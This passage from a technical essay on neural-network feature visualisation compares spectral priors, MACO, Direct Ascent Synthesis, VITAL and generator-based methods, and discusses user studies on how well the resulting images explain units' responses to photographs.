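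*Feature Accentuation* (2024) compares three ways of representing the image on InceptionV1, the network studied in *Feature Visualization*. Its method starts from a photograph instead of noise and exaggerates whatever a unit responds to in it. Optimising pixels produced adversarial noise. The Fourier parameterisation and MACO both produced meaningful changes, but MACO's images were slightly noisier and lower in contrast, and the paper calls MACO "over-constrained" for this task. The comparison is based on visual inspection of examples.

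In this experiment, MACO kept the amplitudes of the starting photograph, which probably explains the low contrast. With all amplitudes fixed, the total contrast cannot rise, so a stronger pattern in one place requires a weaker one elsewhere. Each phase also affects a wave that crosses the whole image, so a local change requires many phases to change together and may leave traces in the background.

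*Feature Accentuation* also needs a penalty that keeps the result close to the photograph. Penalising pixel distance can itself encourage fine patterns, and here it left faint ones all over the background. The article illustrates why with two uniform images in slightly different greys and a third with stripes in both. The striped image looks like the odd one out, but its pixel distance to each uniform image is smaller than the distance between those two (by a factor of √2 if the stripes are equally wide). Measuring distance in an early layer of the network, where edge detectors respond to the stripes, kept the changes on the relevant objects.

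### Adding up many resolutions

Direct Ascent Synthesis approaches the spectrum without a Fourier transform. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, write the image as

x = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ_r resize(P_r)),

where P_r is a square layer of r × r pixels, r runs from 1 to 224, and every layer is enlarged to 224 pixels before the sum. The tanh function keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. All layers change together, in the direction that makes the image's CLIP representation more similar to that of a target text. The resulting image in their example has a power spectrum with a slope close to −2, like a photograph.

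Fort and Whitaker attribute this to the multi-resolution structure but say they lack a complete theory of why it works. For plain gradient steps, counting pixels largely explains the slope. The following calculation, which they do not give, ignores the tanh and assumes ideal enlargement, so that a wave keeps its frequency and amplitude.

Each number in layer r controls about (224/r)² pixels of the final image. Its derivative adds up the gradient over all those pixels, and so a step changes the layer's contribution to a wave by (224/r)² times as much as a step on pixels would. But a layer r pixels wide can only hold waves of up to r/2 cycles. A wave of k cycles therefore receives contributions from the layers with r ≥ 2k:

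gain(k) = Σ (224/r)² (over r from 2k to 224) ≈ 224²/(2k) − 224.

At low frequencies, the first term dominates and the gain falls as 1/k. If the gradient has a flat spectrum, the image's amplitude also falls as 1/k and its power as 1/k², which is the spectrum of natural images.

The agreement is approximate. Between 4 and 32 cycles, the exact sum gives a power slope of about −2.3, and the decline is steeper at higher frequencies. Ordinary interpolation leaves some fine detail in the coarse layers, and the tanh adds more, which may bring the measured slope back towards −2. The result depends on using all the resolutions. With only one layer per octave, the coarsest layer that can represent the wave would dominate the sum, the gain would fall as 1/k², and the power slope would be near −4.

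In this calculation, the sum of resolutions acts only as a preconditioner that makes coarse waves grow faster. The largest layer can represent every image by itself, so the other layers exclude no images and leave the highest possible score unchanged. For the two-wave unit, the fine wave is 38 times fainter than the coarse one if the unit weights both equally, and 2.4 times fainter if it weights the fine wave 16 times as heavily. The picture therefore reflects the unit's preference, whereas MACO gives a ratio of 16 in both cases. But the optimisation could produce high-frequency noise if it ran for long enough. Fort and Whitaker stop after 100 steps of plain stochastic gradient descent.

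They also use two random transformations, shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction and pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each step averages the gradient over 32 altered copies and three CLIP models. In their ablation, optimising pixels directly gave an adversarial pattern. Adding the transformations and the extra models gave some structure but no coherent picture, and then adding the sum of resolutions gave a natural-looking one. They report that neither the transformations nor the sum of resolutions is enough alone, but the ablation illustrates this only for the transformations, because it has no example that uses many resolutions without transformations.

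There are two good reasons to expect the transformations to matter. First, a preconditioner that favours coarse waves does not suppress misleading coarse patterns, and Ortega Caro and colleagues had found that the changes that fool small transformers contain much low-frequency energy. Second, all three CLIP models divide the image into patches of 32 pixels, so their gradients can share the same grid. Averaging over the models would not remove this grid, but random shifts would.

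The quality of the pictures is only partly evidence about what CLIP has learned. For their main gallery, Fort and Whitaker added further targets to each text, steering the image towards phrases such as "volumetric lighting" and away from "multiple exposure". They also steered it away from "Optical Character Recognition", because CLIP otherwise tends to spell out the text in the image. Using three models improved the results only marginally, but some other CLIP models gave much worse images for no obvious reason, even with the same sum of resolutions and the same natural spectrum.

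## Which features a spectral prior reveals and which it hides

A feature visualisation can answer two different questions: which possible input excites a unit most, and what in real photographs excites it. The answers can be completely different. Suppose that a unit's activation is

a = max(c, 10(h − 5)),

where c and h are the amplitudes of a coarse and a fine wave, measured in standard deviations across photographs. A fine wave above five standard deviations hardly ever occurs in a photograph, so in practice the unit detects the coarse wave and ignores the fine one. But if both amplitudes can go up to 10, the coarse wave alone gives an activation of 10 and the fine wave alone gives 50. The input that excites this unit most is fine noise.

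### The argument for a spectral prior

A spectral prior is supposed to make the visualisation answer the question about photographs. The argument for using one has three premises:

1. In use, a network sees only images whose spectra are close to natural.
2. A pattern with a spectrum far from natural therefore never drives a unit in use.
3. A spectral prior removes only such patterns.

If all three were true, the prior would cost nothing, because the visualisation would still show everything that drives the unit in practice.

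Most images given to networks that classify photographs have roughly natural power spectra, although ordinary photographs differ several-fold in their share of fine detail. Screenshots, scanned pages and pictures from faulty cameras can deviate further from the typical spectrum.

The inference from whole images to the patterns within them is weaker, because a spectrum describes a whole image but many units respond to only a small part of it. If a patch of static with the same contrast as the rest covers 5% of a photograph, the top octave's share of the energy rises only from 15% to 18%. The photograph's spectrum is still ordinary, but a unit whose receptive field lies within the patch receives only static.

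Fine detail that is far too strong in a visualisation can still be relevant, because it may occur in photographs at a lower strength and drive the unit there. Plain gradient ascent exaggerates the fine wave in the two-wave unit with the larger fine weight, but that wave does produce half of the unit's response on photographs. Wolff and colleagues' blurring experiment suggests that real classifiers use fine detail too.

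Some spectral priors remove natural patterns along with unnatural ones. A low-pass filter, for example, removes fine detail even when it is no stronger than in natural images. MACO instead gives every visualisation the average amount of fine detail found in natural images, even if the unit doesn't respond to it.

Very unnatural images can also have a natural spectrum. If the pixel values of a photograph have a standard deviation of 0.25, an adversarial change of the size that Szegedy and colleagues found (0.0065) has less than 0.1% of the photograph's energy. The altered photograph, which the network labels "ostrich", has practically the same spectrum as the original, and an average spectrum doesn't constrain the exact arrangement of pixel changes that fools the network.

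A spectral prior is useful for weakening patterns that are much stronger than they are in any photograph, but a viewer can't assume that whatever it suppressed was irrelevant.

### The argument for the noisy image

One can also argue that the noisy image is the faithful one, because the network responds more strongly to fine noise than to photographs. A researcher who suppresses the noise because people can't interpret it is hiding that fact. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) raise this concern in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asking whether attractive visualisations show what a network is selective for and noting that adversarial examples may point to features that people cannot perceive. Fel and colleagues' ablation of MACO also showed that making visualisations more readable lowers the activation they produce.

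This argument is right about the input that most excites the unit, which is also the input that matters for defending a network against attacks. But the noisy image isn't a neutral picture of the unit either, because it depends on the choice of pixel distance.

An extreme input is also a poor summary of how a unit behaves. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, point out that describing a function generally takes more than knowing its extremes. The unit at the start of this section reaches its maximum on an input that no photograph will ever match.

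A direct check is to remove fine detail from photographs, rather than from the visualisation, and measure how much the unit's activation changes. If the activation falls a lot, a smooth visualisation is hiding detail that matters to the unit, but if it hardly changes, the noise in the visualisation has little to do with how the unit responds to photographs.

### High-low frequency detectors

Some units detect fine detail itself. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a, an early layer of InceptionV1, that respond to fine texture on one side and smoothness on the other. A strict low-pass filter would remove the texture and leave the whole image smooth.

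There is good evidence that the texture is part of the feature and not just noise from the optimisation:

- **Photographs.** The images that activate one of these neurons most include a microphone's metal lattice against a blurred background, the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, and brushed metal beside a shiny screen.
- **Artificial test images.** Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations when the images had a high frequency on one side and a low frequency on the other. Together, the neurons covered the full circle.
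- **Weights.** The connections from the previous layer fall into two groups, one from neurons that respond to high frequencies and one from neurons that respond to low ones. Where one group excites the detector, the other inhibits it.

The next layer uses these neurons mainly to find the edges of objects, since a sharp object often stands in front of a blurred background. Eight of the 20 neurons in that layer most strongly connected to them help detect boundaries. Similar detectors exist in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always about 30% of the way through the network.

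MACO should be able to show such a feature, because changing the phases can move fine detail to one side of the image. If all the fine detail moves to one half, its energy per pixel there doubles and its amplitude rises by a factor of 1.4, while the other half becomes smooth. Showing the feature even requires some protection against noise, because a checkerboard pattern from strided layers could cover the smooth half and hide the contrast.

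*High-Low Frequency Detectors* also makes the stronger claim that, in a visualisation, every pixel that differs from the starting noise changed because this made the neuron more active. This is not quite true with a spectral prior, which spreads changes to neighbouring pixels. In the earlier loop of four pixels, each pixel has variance 5, covariance 2 with its neighbours and covariance 1 with the pixel opposite. If the gradient is (1, −0.1, 0, 0), then Σg is (4.8, 1.5, 0.8, 1.9). This step raises the activation overall, but it also brightens two pixels that the unit ignores, as well as the second pixel, where brightening alone would lower the activation. The case for high-low frequency detectors doesn't depend on the claim, because the photographs, test images and weights all support it.

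### Textures

Units that detect fur, grass or gravel pose a different problem because they may depend on how much of a texture is present and at what scale, but not on where each hair, blade or stone lies. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows units for cat fur and turtle shells in a later layer of InceptionV1.

Cadena, Weis and colleagues, in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, found units like this in VGG-19. They synthesised several images at once and rewarded both high activation and a large distance between the two most similar images. One unit responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, whatever the position and orientation of its lines, as long as the grid had the right scale. For the units in that layer, the reward for diversity increased the smallest distance between images by a factor of 2 to 100, while the average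 activation stayed above 90% of its maximum.

A single visualisation can't show this indifference. If the unit responds only slightly more to one grid position than to the others, gradient ascent will keep producing that position, and a viewer may wrongly conclude that it matters.

Texture units are also a weak point of MACO. In a simple model, the unit passes a filter over the image and adds up the squares of its outputs. If the image wraps around at its edges, this sum equals

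a = (1/N) Σ |H(k)|² |F(k)|²,

where N is the number of pixels, and H(k) and F(k) are the Fourier coefficients of the filter and the image. The formula contains no phases. MACO fixes the amplitudes |F(k)|, so it can't change the activation at all, and it would return the cloudy image it started with.

Real units are less extreme. For example, a unit with a threshold responds more strongly when the texture is concentrated in one place, and adjusting the phases can concentrate it. But an image filled with fur can contain more fine detail than the average photograph, and MACO cannot provide the extra high-frequency energy.

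Cadena and colleagues used a weaker spectral prior than the natural covariance Σ. They divided each frequency component of the gradient by √f, which weakens a 100-cycle wave by a factor of 10 relative to a 1-cycle wave, while Σ weakens it by a factor of 10,000.

### Fine-grained shortcuts

The most harmful mistake would be to miss a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the class in the training data by accident. Suppose most photographs of one class come from a camera that leaves a faint, fixed pattern at 100 cycles. A network could learn to recognise the camera, much as Ortega Caro and colleagues' small-filter networks learned a hidden high-frequency signal. It would then fail on photographs from other cameras.

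A low-pass filter removes the pattern from the visualisation. With Σg, the pattern may remain in its correct proportion but be too faint to see beside the coarse structure. MACO gives it the natural amplitude and the right phases, but a viewer would probably mistake it for ordinary grain. In all three cases, the image might show a convincing object but no visible sign of the shortcut.

Plain gradient ascent would draw the pattern strongly, but would probably mix it with noise from other sources, and a viewer couldn't tell which part of the resulting static is the shortcut.

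Numerical tests are more promising than inspecting the images by eye. A researcher could filter the suspect band out of test photographs and measure the fall in accuracy. They could also run MACO many times from different starting phases. For a linear unit, the waves it uses end up with the same phase in every run, while the phases of the others stay random, so a plot of phase agreement across runs would show even a faint pattern.

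### Whether people learn more from synthetic images than from photographs

If spectral priors make visualisations informative about photographs, people who see the visualisations should be able to predict how a unit responds to new photographs. Borowski and colleagues tested this with the method from *Feature Visualization*, which combines the Fourier parameterisation with random transformations.

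In each trial, participants saw two photographs and had to pick the one that strongly activated a particular channel of InceptionV1. As a guide, they also saw nine reference images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it very little. The reference images were either synthetic or other photographs from ImageNet.

In the first experiment, with 10 participants, accuracy was 82% with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Without references it was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, the gap was larger, at 72% with synthetic references and 91% with photographs, and experts did no better than lay people. With only one strongly activating reference image, accuracy was about 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs.

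Photographs may have an unfair advantage because the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to show how units behave on natural inputs, so the task measures the right thing. This reply is convincing if the question is how a unit responds to photographs, but not if the question is which input excites it most. They also acknowledge that they used test images from the extremes of each channel's activation range, which made the task easier than predicting typical activations.

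Photographs may also help participants merely because certain features occur together. If dogs' eyes always appear with dogs' faces, a participant can pick the right photograph without knowing which of the two the unit detects. Synthetic images are supposed to have the advantage of separating such features.

Zimmermann and colleagues designed a task that should reward this advantage. As in Fel and colleagues' later study, participants chose between two partly covered copies of a photograph. Each covered area was 90 × 90 pixels. The study used 323 online participants and two experts, who were the study's first authors. These were the online participants' results:

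| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for one patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

The photographs lost their lead over the synthetic images, which fits the idea that some of their earlier advantage came from features that merely occur together. But the synthetic images did not overtake them. All types of reference image helped only slightly, and always covering the less varied area would have been right in 63% of trials without any reference image.

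Neither study can isolate the effect of the spectral prior, because neither included images from plain gradient ascent. They show that a method with a spectral prior does not explain responses to photographs better than a few well-chosen photographs do. Fel and colleagues' later study found MACO more helpful than this older method, but did not compare it with reference photographs.

The poor results matter less if visualisations are used only to label units. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* compares a visualisation to a variable name in a program, which replaces an arbitrary number with a meaningful symbol. A name can be useful without explaining how the program works, but it can also be wrong. For example, a smooth image would be the wrong label for a unit that detects fine texture.

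Photographs have another advantage. *Feature Visualization* points out that a dataset contains images that activate a unit to many different degrees, while optimisation usually gives one extreme example. But showing photographs together with optimised images did not raise accuracy in Zimmermann and colleagues' task.

### Natural spectra and natural activations

An image with a natural spectrum can still produce unusual activations inside the network. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, measured this for class visualisations of InceptionV1, again made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for a visualisation and those for photographs of the same class. They scaled the result so that 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity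 between photographs of different classes.

The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a visualisation of a cat produced activations no more similar to those from a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza did. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images.

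This evidence is weakest for the early layers. Two photographs of cats may share little more there than any two photographs do, so 0 and 1 could be close together on the original scale. A visualisation can also contain several cats in unusual positions, which changes the activations at each location even if the features are the same. Neither explanation works as well for the middle layers, which are supposed to detect parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them.

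*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) tries to make the activations themselves natural. It criticises MACO and the Fourier method for producing repetitive patterns that are hard to interpret. A fixed spectrum rules out exact repetition. For example, an image made of four identical columns contains only waves whose number of cycles across the image is a multiple of four, while MACO requires the natural amplitude at every frequency. MACO can still produce many slightly different copies of an eye or a wheel.

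VITAL starts with a set of reference photographs, such as 50 from the class of interest. For each channel in several layers, it sorts the current image's activations across all positions, and the optimisation reduces their squared differences from the sorted activations for the reference photographs. If a channel has the values (5, 1, 0, 0) for a typical photograph and (4, 5, 3, 4) for the current image, the second list becomes (5, 4, 4, 3) when sorted. The method therefore keeps the strongest response and pushes the other three down, which leaves one copy of the pattern instead of several.

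Sorting discards position, so a photograph and a scrambled version of it can match almost equally well. This may be why the method has trouble with objects that have complex layouts, such as ambulances, and gets the details of a Persian cat's face wrong.

VITAL also includes a total variation penalty, so it still uses some spectral prior. For units inside the network, it weights the activations by how relevant they are to the unit. This is meant to exclude things like grass that often appears behind an animal but does not activate the unit.

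In the first of two user studies by Görgün and colleagues, 58 people rated how well images matched a class name, rated how well images of inner units matched strongly activating photographs, and described images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The comparison with photographs favours VITAL, however, because it builds its images to match the activations of the same kind of photographs. The free descriptions are better evidence, since participants had no hint of the class. A text model scored how close each description was to the class name, and VITAL's median score was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods.

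The second study had 42 participants and used a task like that of Zimmermann and colleagues. The study covered four classes and nine inner units of a ResNet50. DeepInversion, another method based on activation statistics, can only visualise classes.

| | VITAL | DeepInversion | MACO | Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 100% | 100% | 93% | 90% |
| Inner units | 95% | – | 89% | 87% |

These differences are small. The exact percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method for the classes and 126 for the inner units. If those were the counts, VITAL beat MACO by three correct answers on the classes and eight on the inner units.

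VITAL's advantage is much larger when a machine classifies the images. CLIP identified the correct class in 67% of VITAL's images of ResNet50 classes, 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs. The comparison may not have used MACO's best settings, though. ResNet50 itself assigned only 29% of the MACO images to the intended class, whereas other networks correctly classified 91% of Fel and colleagues' MACO images for a ResNetV2.

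A more basic problem is that VITAL's standard objective for classes doesn't include the class logit. It only matches the responses of earlier layers to those that photographs of the class produce. Two networks that differ only in the weights of their final layer would therefore give the same image of a zebra, even if one final layer gave no weight to stripes. Adding 20 photographs of other classes to the reference set lowered CLIP's recognition rate from 67% to 47%, which confirms how much the reference photographs matter. The image shows features that the network detects in photographs of zebras, but the network may not use those features to classify an image as a zebra.

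### Learned generators

A stronger way to get realistic images is to search only among the outputs of a generator trained on photographs, as Nguyen and colleagues did. *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019) describes such a method, XDream, for real neurons, whose gradients nobody can compute. A genetic algorithm changes the generator's input codes and keeps those whose images produce the strongest responses. A typical run has 500 generations of 20 images.

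Xiao and Kreiman tested a generator as the prior on seven networks. For most units, the best synthetic image produced a stronger response than any of the 1.4 million photographs in ImageNet. One class unit reached an activation of 72.4, compared with 40.6 for the best photograph. So even a prior as strong as a generator doesn't keep activations within the range that natural images produce.

Using a genetic algorithm to search over raw pixels worked poorly except for units in an early layer. This is weak evidence about high-frequency noise, because the search used no gradients and genetic algorithms have difficulty optimising so many pixel values independently.

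If a visualisation made with a generator shows a face with two eyes, the unit may respond only to one eye, and the generator may have added the rest because eyes usually appear in faces. Görgün and colleagues reject generators for this reason. Cadena and colleagues' method has a milder form of the problem, because it favours images to which a model trained on small photographs assigns high probability.

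Repeating the search from different starting points does not solve this. Xiao and Kreiman found that ten random starts gave images with similar colours and shapes, but all ten used the same generator. A better test is to repeat the search with generators trained on different photographs. A feature that still appears probably comes from the unit. One can also edit the image, for example by removing the second eye, and see whether the activation falls.

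The clearest advantage of a spectral prior is that it can't supply a recognisable object. An average amplitude spectrum has one number for each frequency and no phases, so it contains no faces, wheels or dogs. The prior can make an image smoother or hide fine detail. If a face appears in a visualisation whose only prior is spectral, the information about faces must have come from the network.

### Images from a vision-language model

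Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) relied on this advantage in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, which tested whether Gemma 3, a model that processes both images and text, represents a word and a picture of the same thing in similar ways. They took the activations for a word such as "Jupiter" at a chosen layer, subtracted the average activations for 100 other words, and synthesised an image whose activations pointed in the resulting direction. Then they asked GPT-5 what the image showed.

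With a hint about the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and about half of the activities from layer 1. It identified the season about 70% of the time, though guessing among the four would give 25%. Without hints, it reliably recognised only the animals, at about 45%.

The spectral prior followed Direct Ascent Synthesis in building the image as a sum of layers at different resolutions, with random shifts and noise. The image was 448 pixels wide, and its layers ranged from 448 pixels down to 8 in steps of 20. By the same calculation as before, which ignores the tanh, waves of up to 4 cycles across the image grow almost 60 times as fast as a wave of 64 cycles if their gradients are equal. This strongly favours large, simple shapes. The setup also gave more weight to the centre of the image, which encourages a single object.

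The prior cannot produce a giraffe unless the model associates the word with the picture. It therefore makes the positive results legible, but their content comes from the model. Negative results are less reliable. Recognition collapsed in Gemma's middle layers and was near zero for famous people at every layer, and either failure could come from the optimisation rather than the model. Wybitul and colleagues call their results a lower bound and say that the regularisation may already be too restrictive. A prior that favours large shapes would probably hide a face that people recognise by fine details.

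"Layer one" refers to the first layer of the language model, which receives the image only after a complete vision encoder has processed it. The result therefore shows that the match between words and pictures exists when image information enters the language model, not that it exists at the start of visual processing.

### Images for a model of the brain

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* also argues against learned generators, because a face in the image might come from the generator rather than from the model's face-selective area. It presents its own method as the missing test without priors. TRIBE v2 predicts brain activity from the activations of a video network. The method optimises still images to raise the predicted activity in one brain region relative to the rest of the cortex.

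For the face-selective area, the best synthetic image had a predicted activation of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 predicted for a photograph of a face. The predictions for a drawing and random noise were 0.039 and −0.020. This comparison uses only one photograph, and nobody measured the images' effect on people's brains.

The method has a strong spectral prior. It optimises Fourier coefficients on a 64 × 64 grid and enlarges the result to 256 × 256 pixels by filling the missing frequencies with zeros. The enlarged image could hold waves of up to 128 cycles, but the grid allows only 32. This limit removes about 94% of the coefficients, but the remaining frequencies hold roughly 70% of the energy of a natural image. A sigmoid function adds a little fine detail back.

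A penalty on the sum of the squared coefficients is also supposed to discourage high-frequency texture. As written, it treats all frequencies alike, so it penalises overall contrast. The limit of 32 cycles probably accounts for most of the reduction in high-frequency texture.

Without that limit, the face would probably have been much harder to see. In a related experiment, the activation of the face area was 13.3 times the average elsewhere when the search started at low resolution and added finer detail later, compared with 3.6 times when it started at full resolution. But a frequency limit cannot produce eyes and a mouth, so those must have come from the model. The fourfold activation doesn't depend on the prior in the same way. Restricting the search can only lower the highest activation available, so without the limit the gap between the best possible image and the photograph would be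 at least as large.

The same settings gave different images for different brain regions, so the prior can't explain those differences either. From the first visual area, V1, to the fourth, V4, the patterns became larger and more organised, as neuroscientists would expect. But the prior may have affected the size of this difference. V1 responds to small edges, and if the model's V1 responds most strongly to patterns finer than 32 cycles, the method could not have shown them.

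Selecting images by eye also influenced the results. In the figure comparing all regions, one of the five images for the face area was replaced with the clearest face the method ever produced. The paper recommends choosing representative images by inspection because the image with the highest activation isn't always the clearest. Unlike a frequency limit, this selection relies on a person's knowledge of what a face looks like. All the runs for this area produced some facial features, so the selection mainly affects how clear the face looks.
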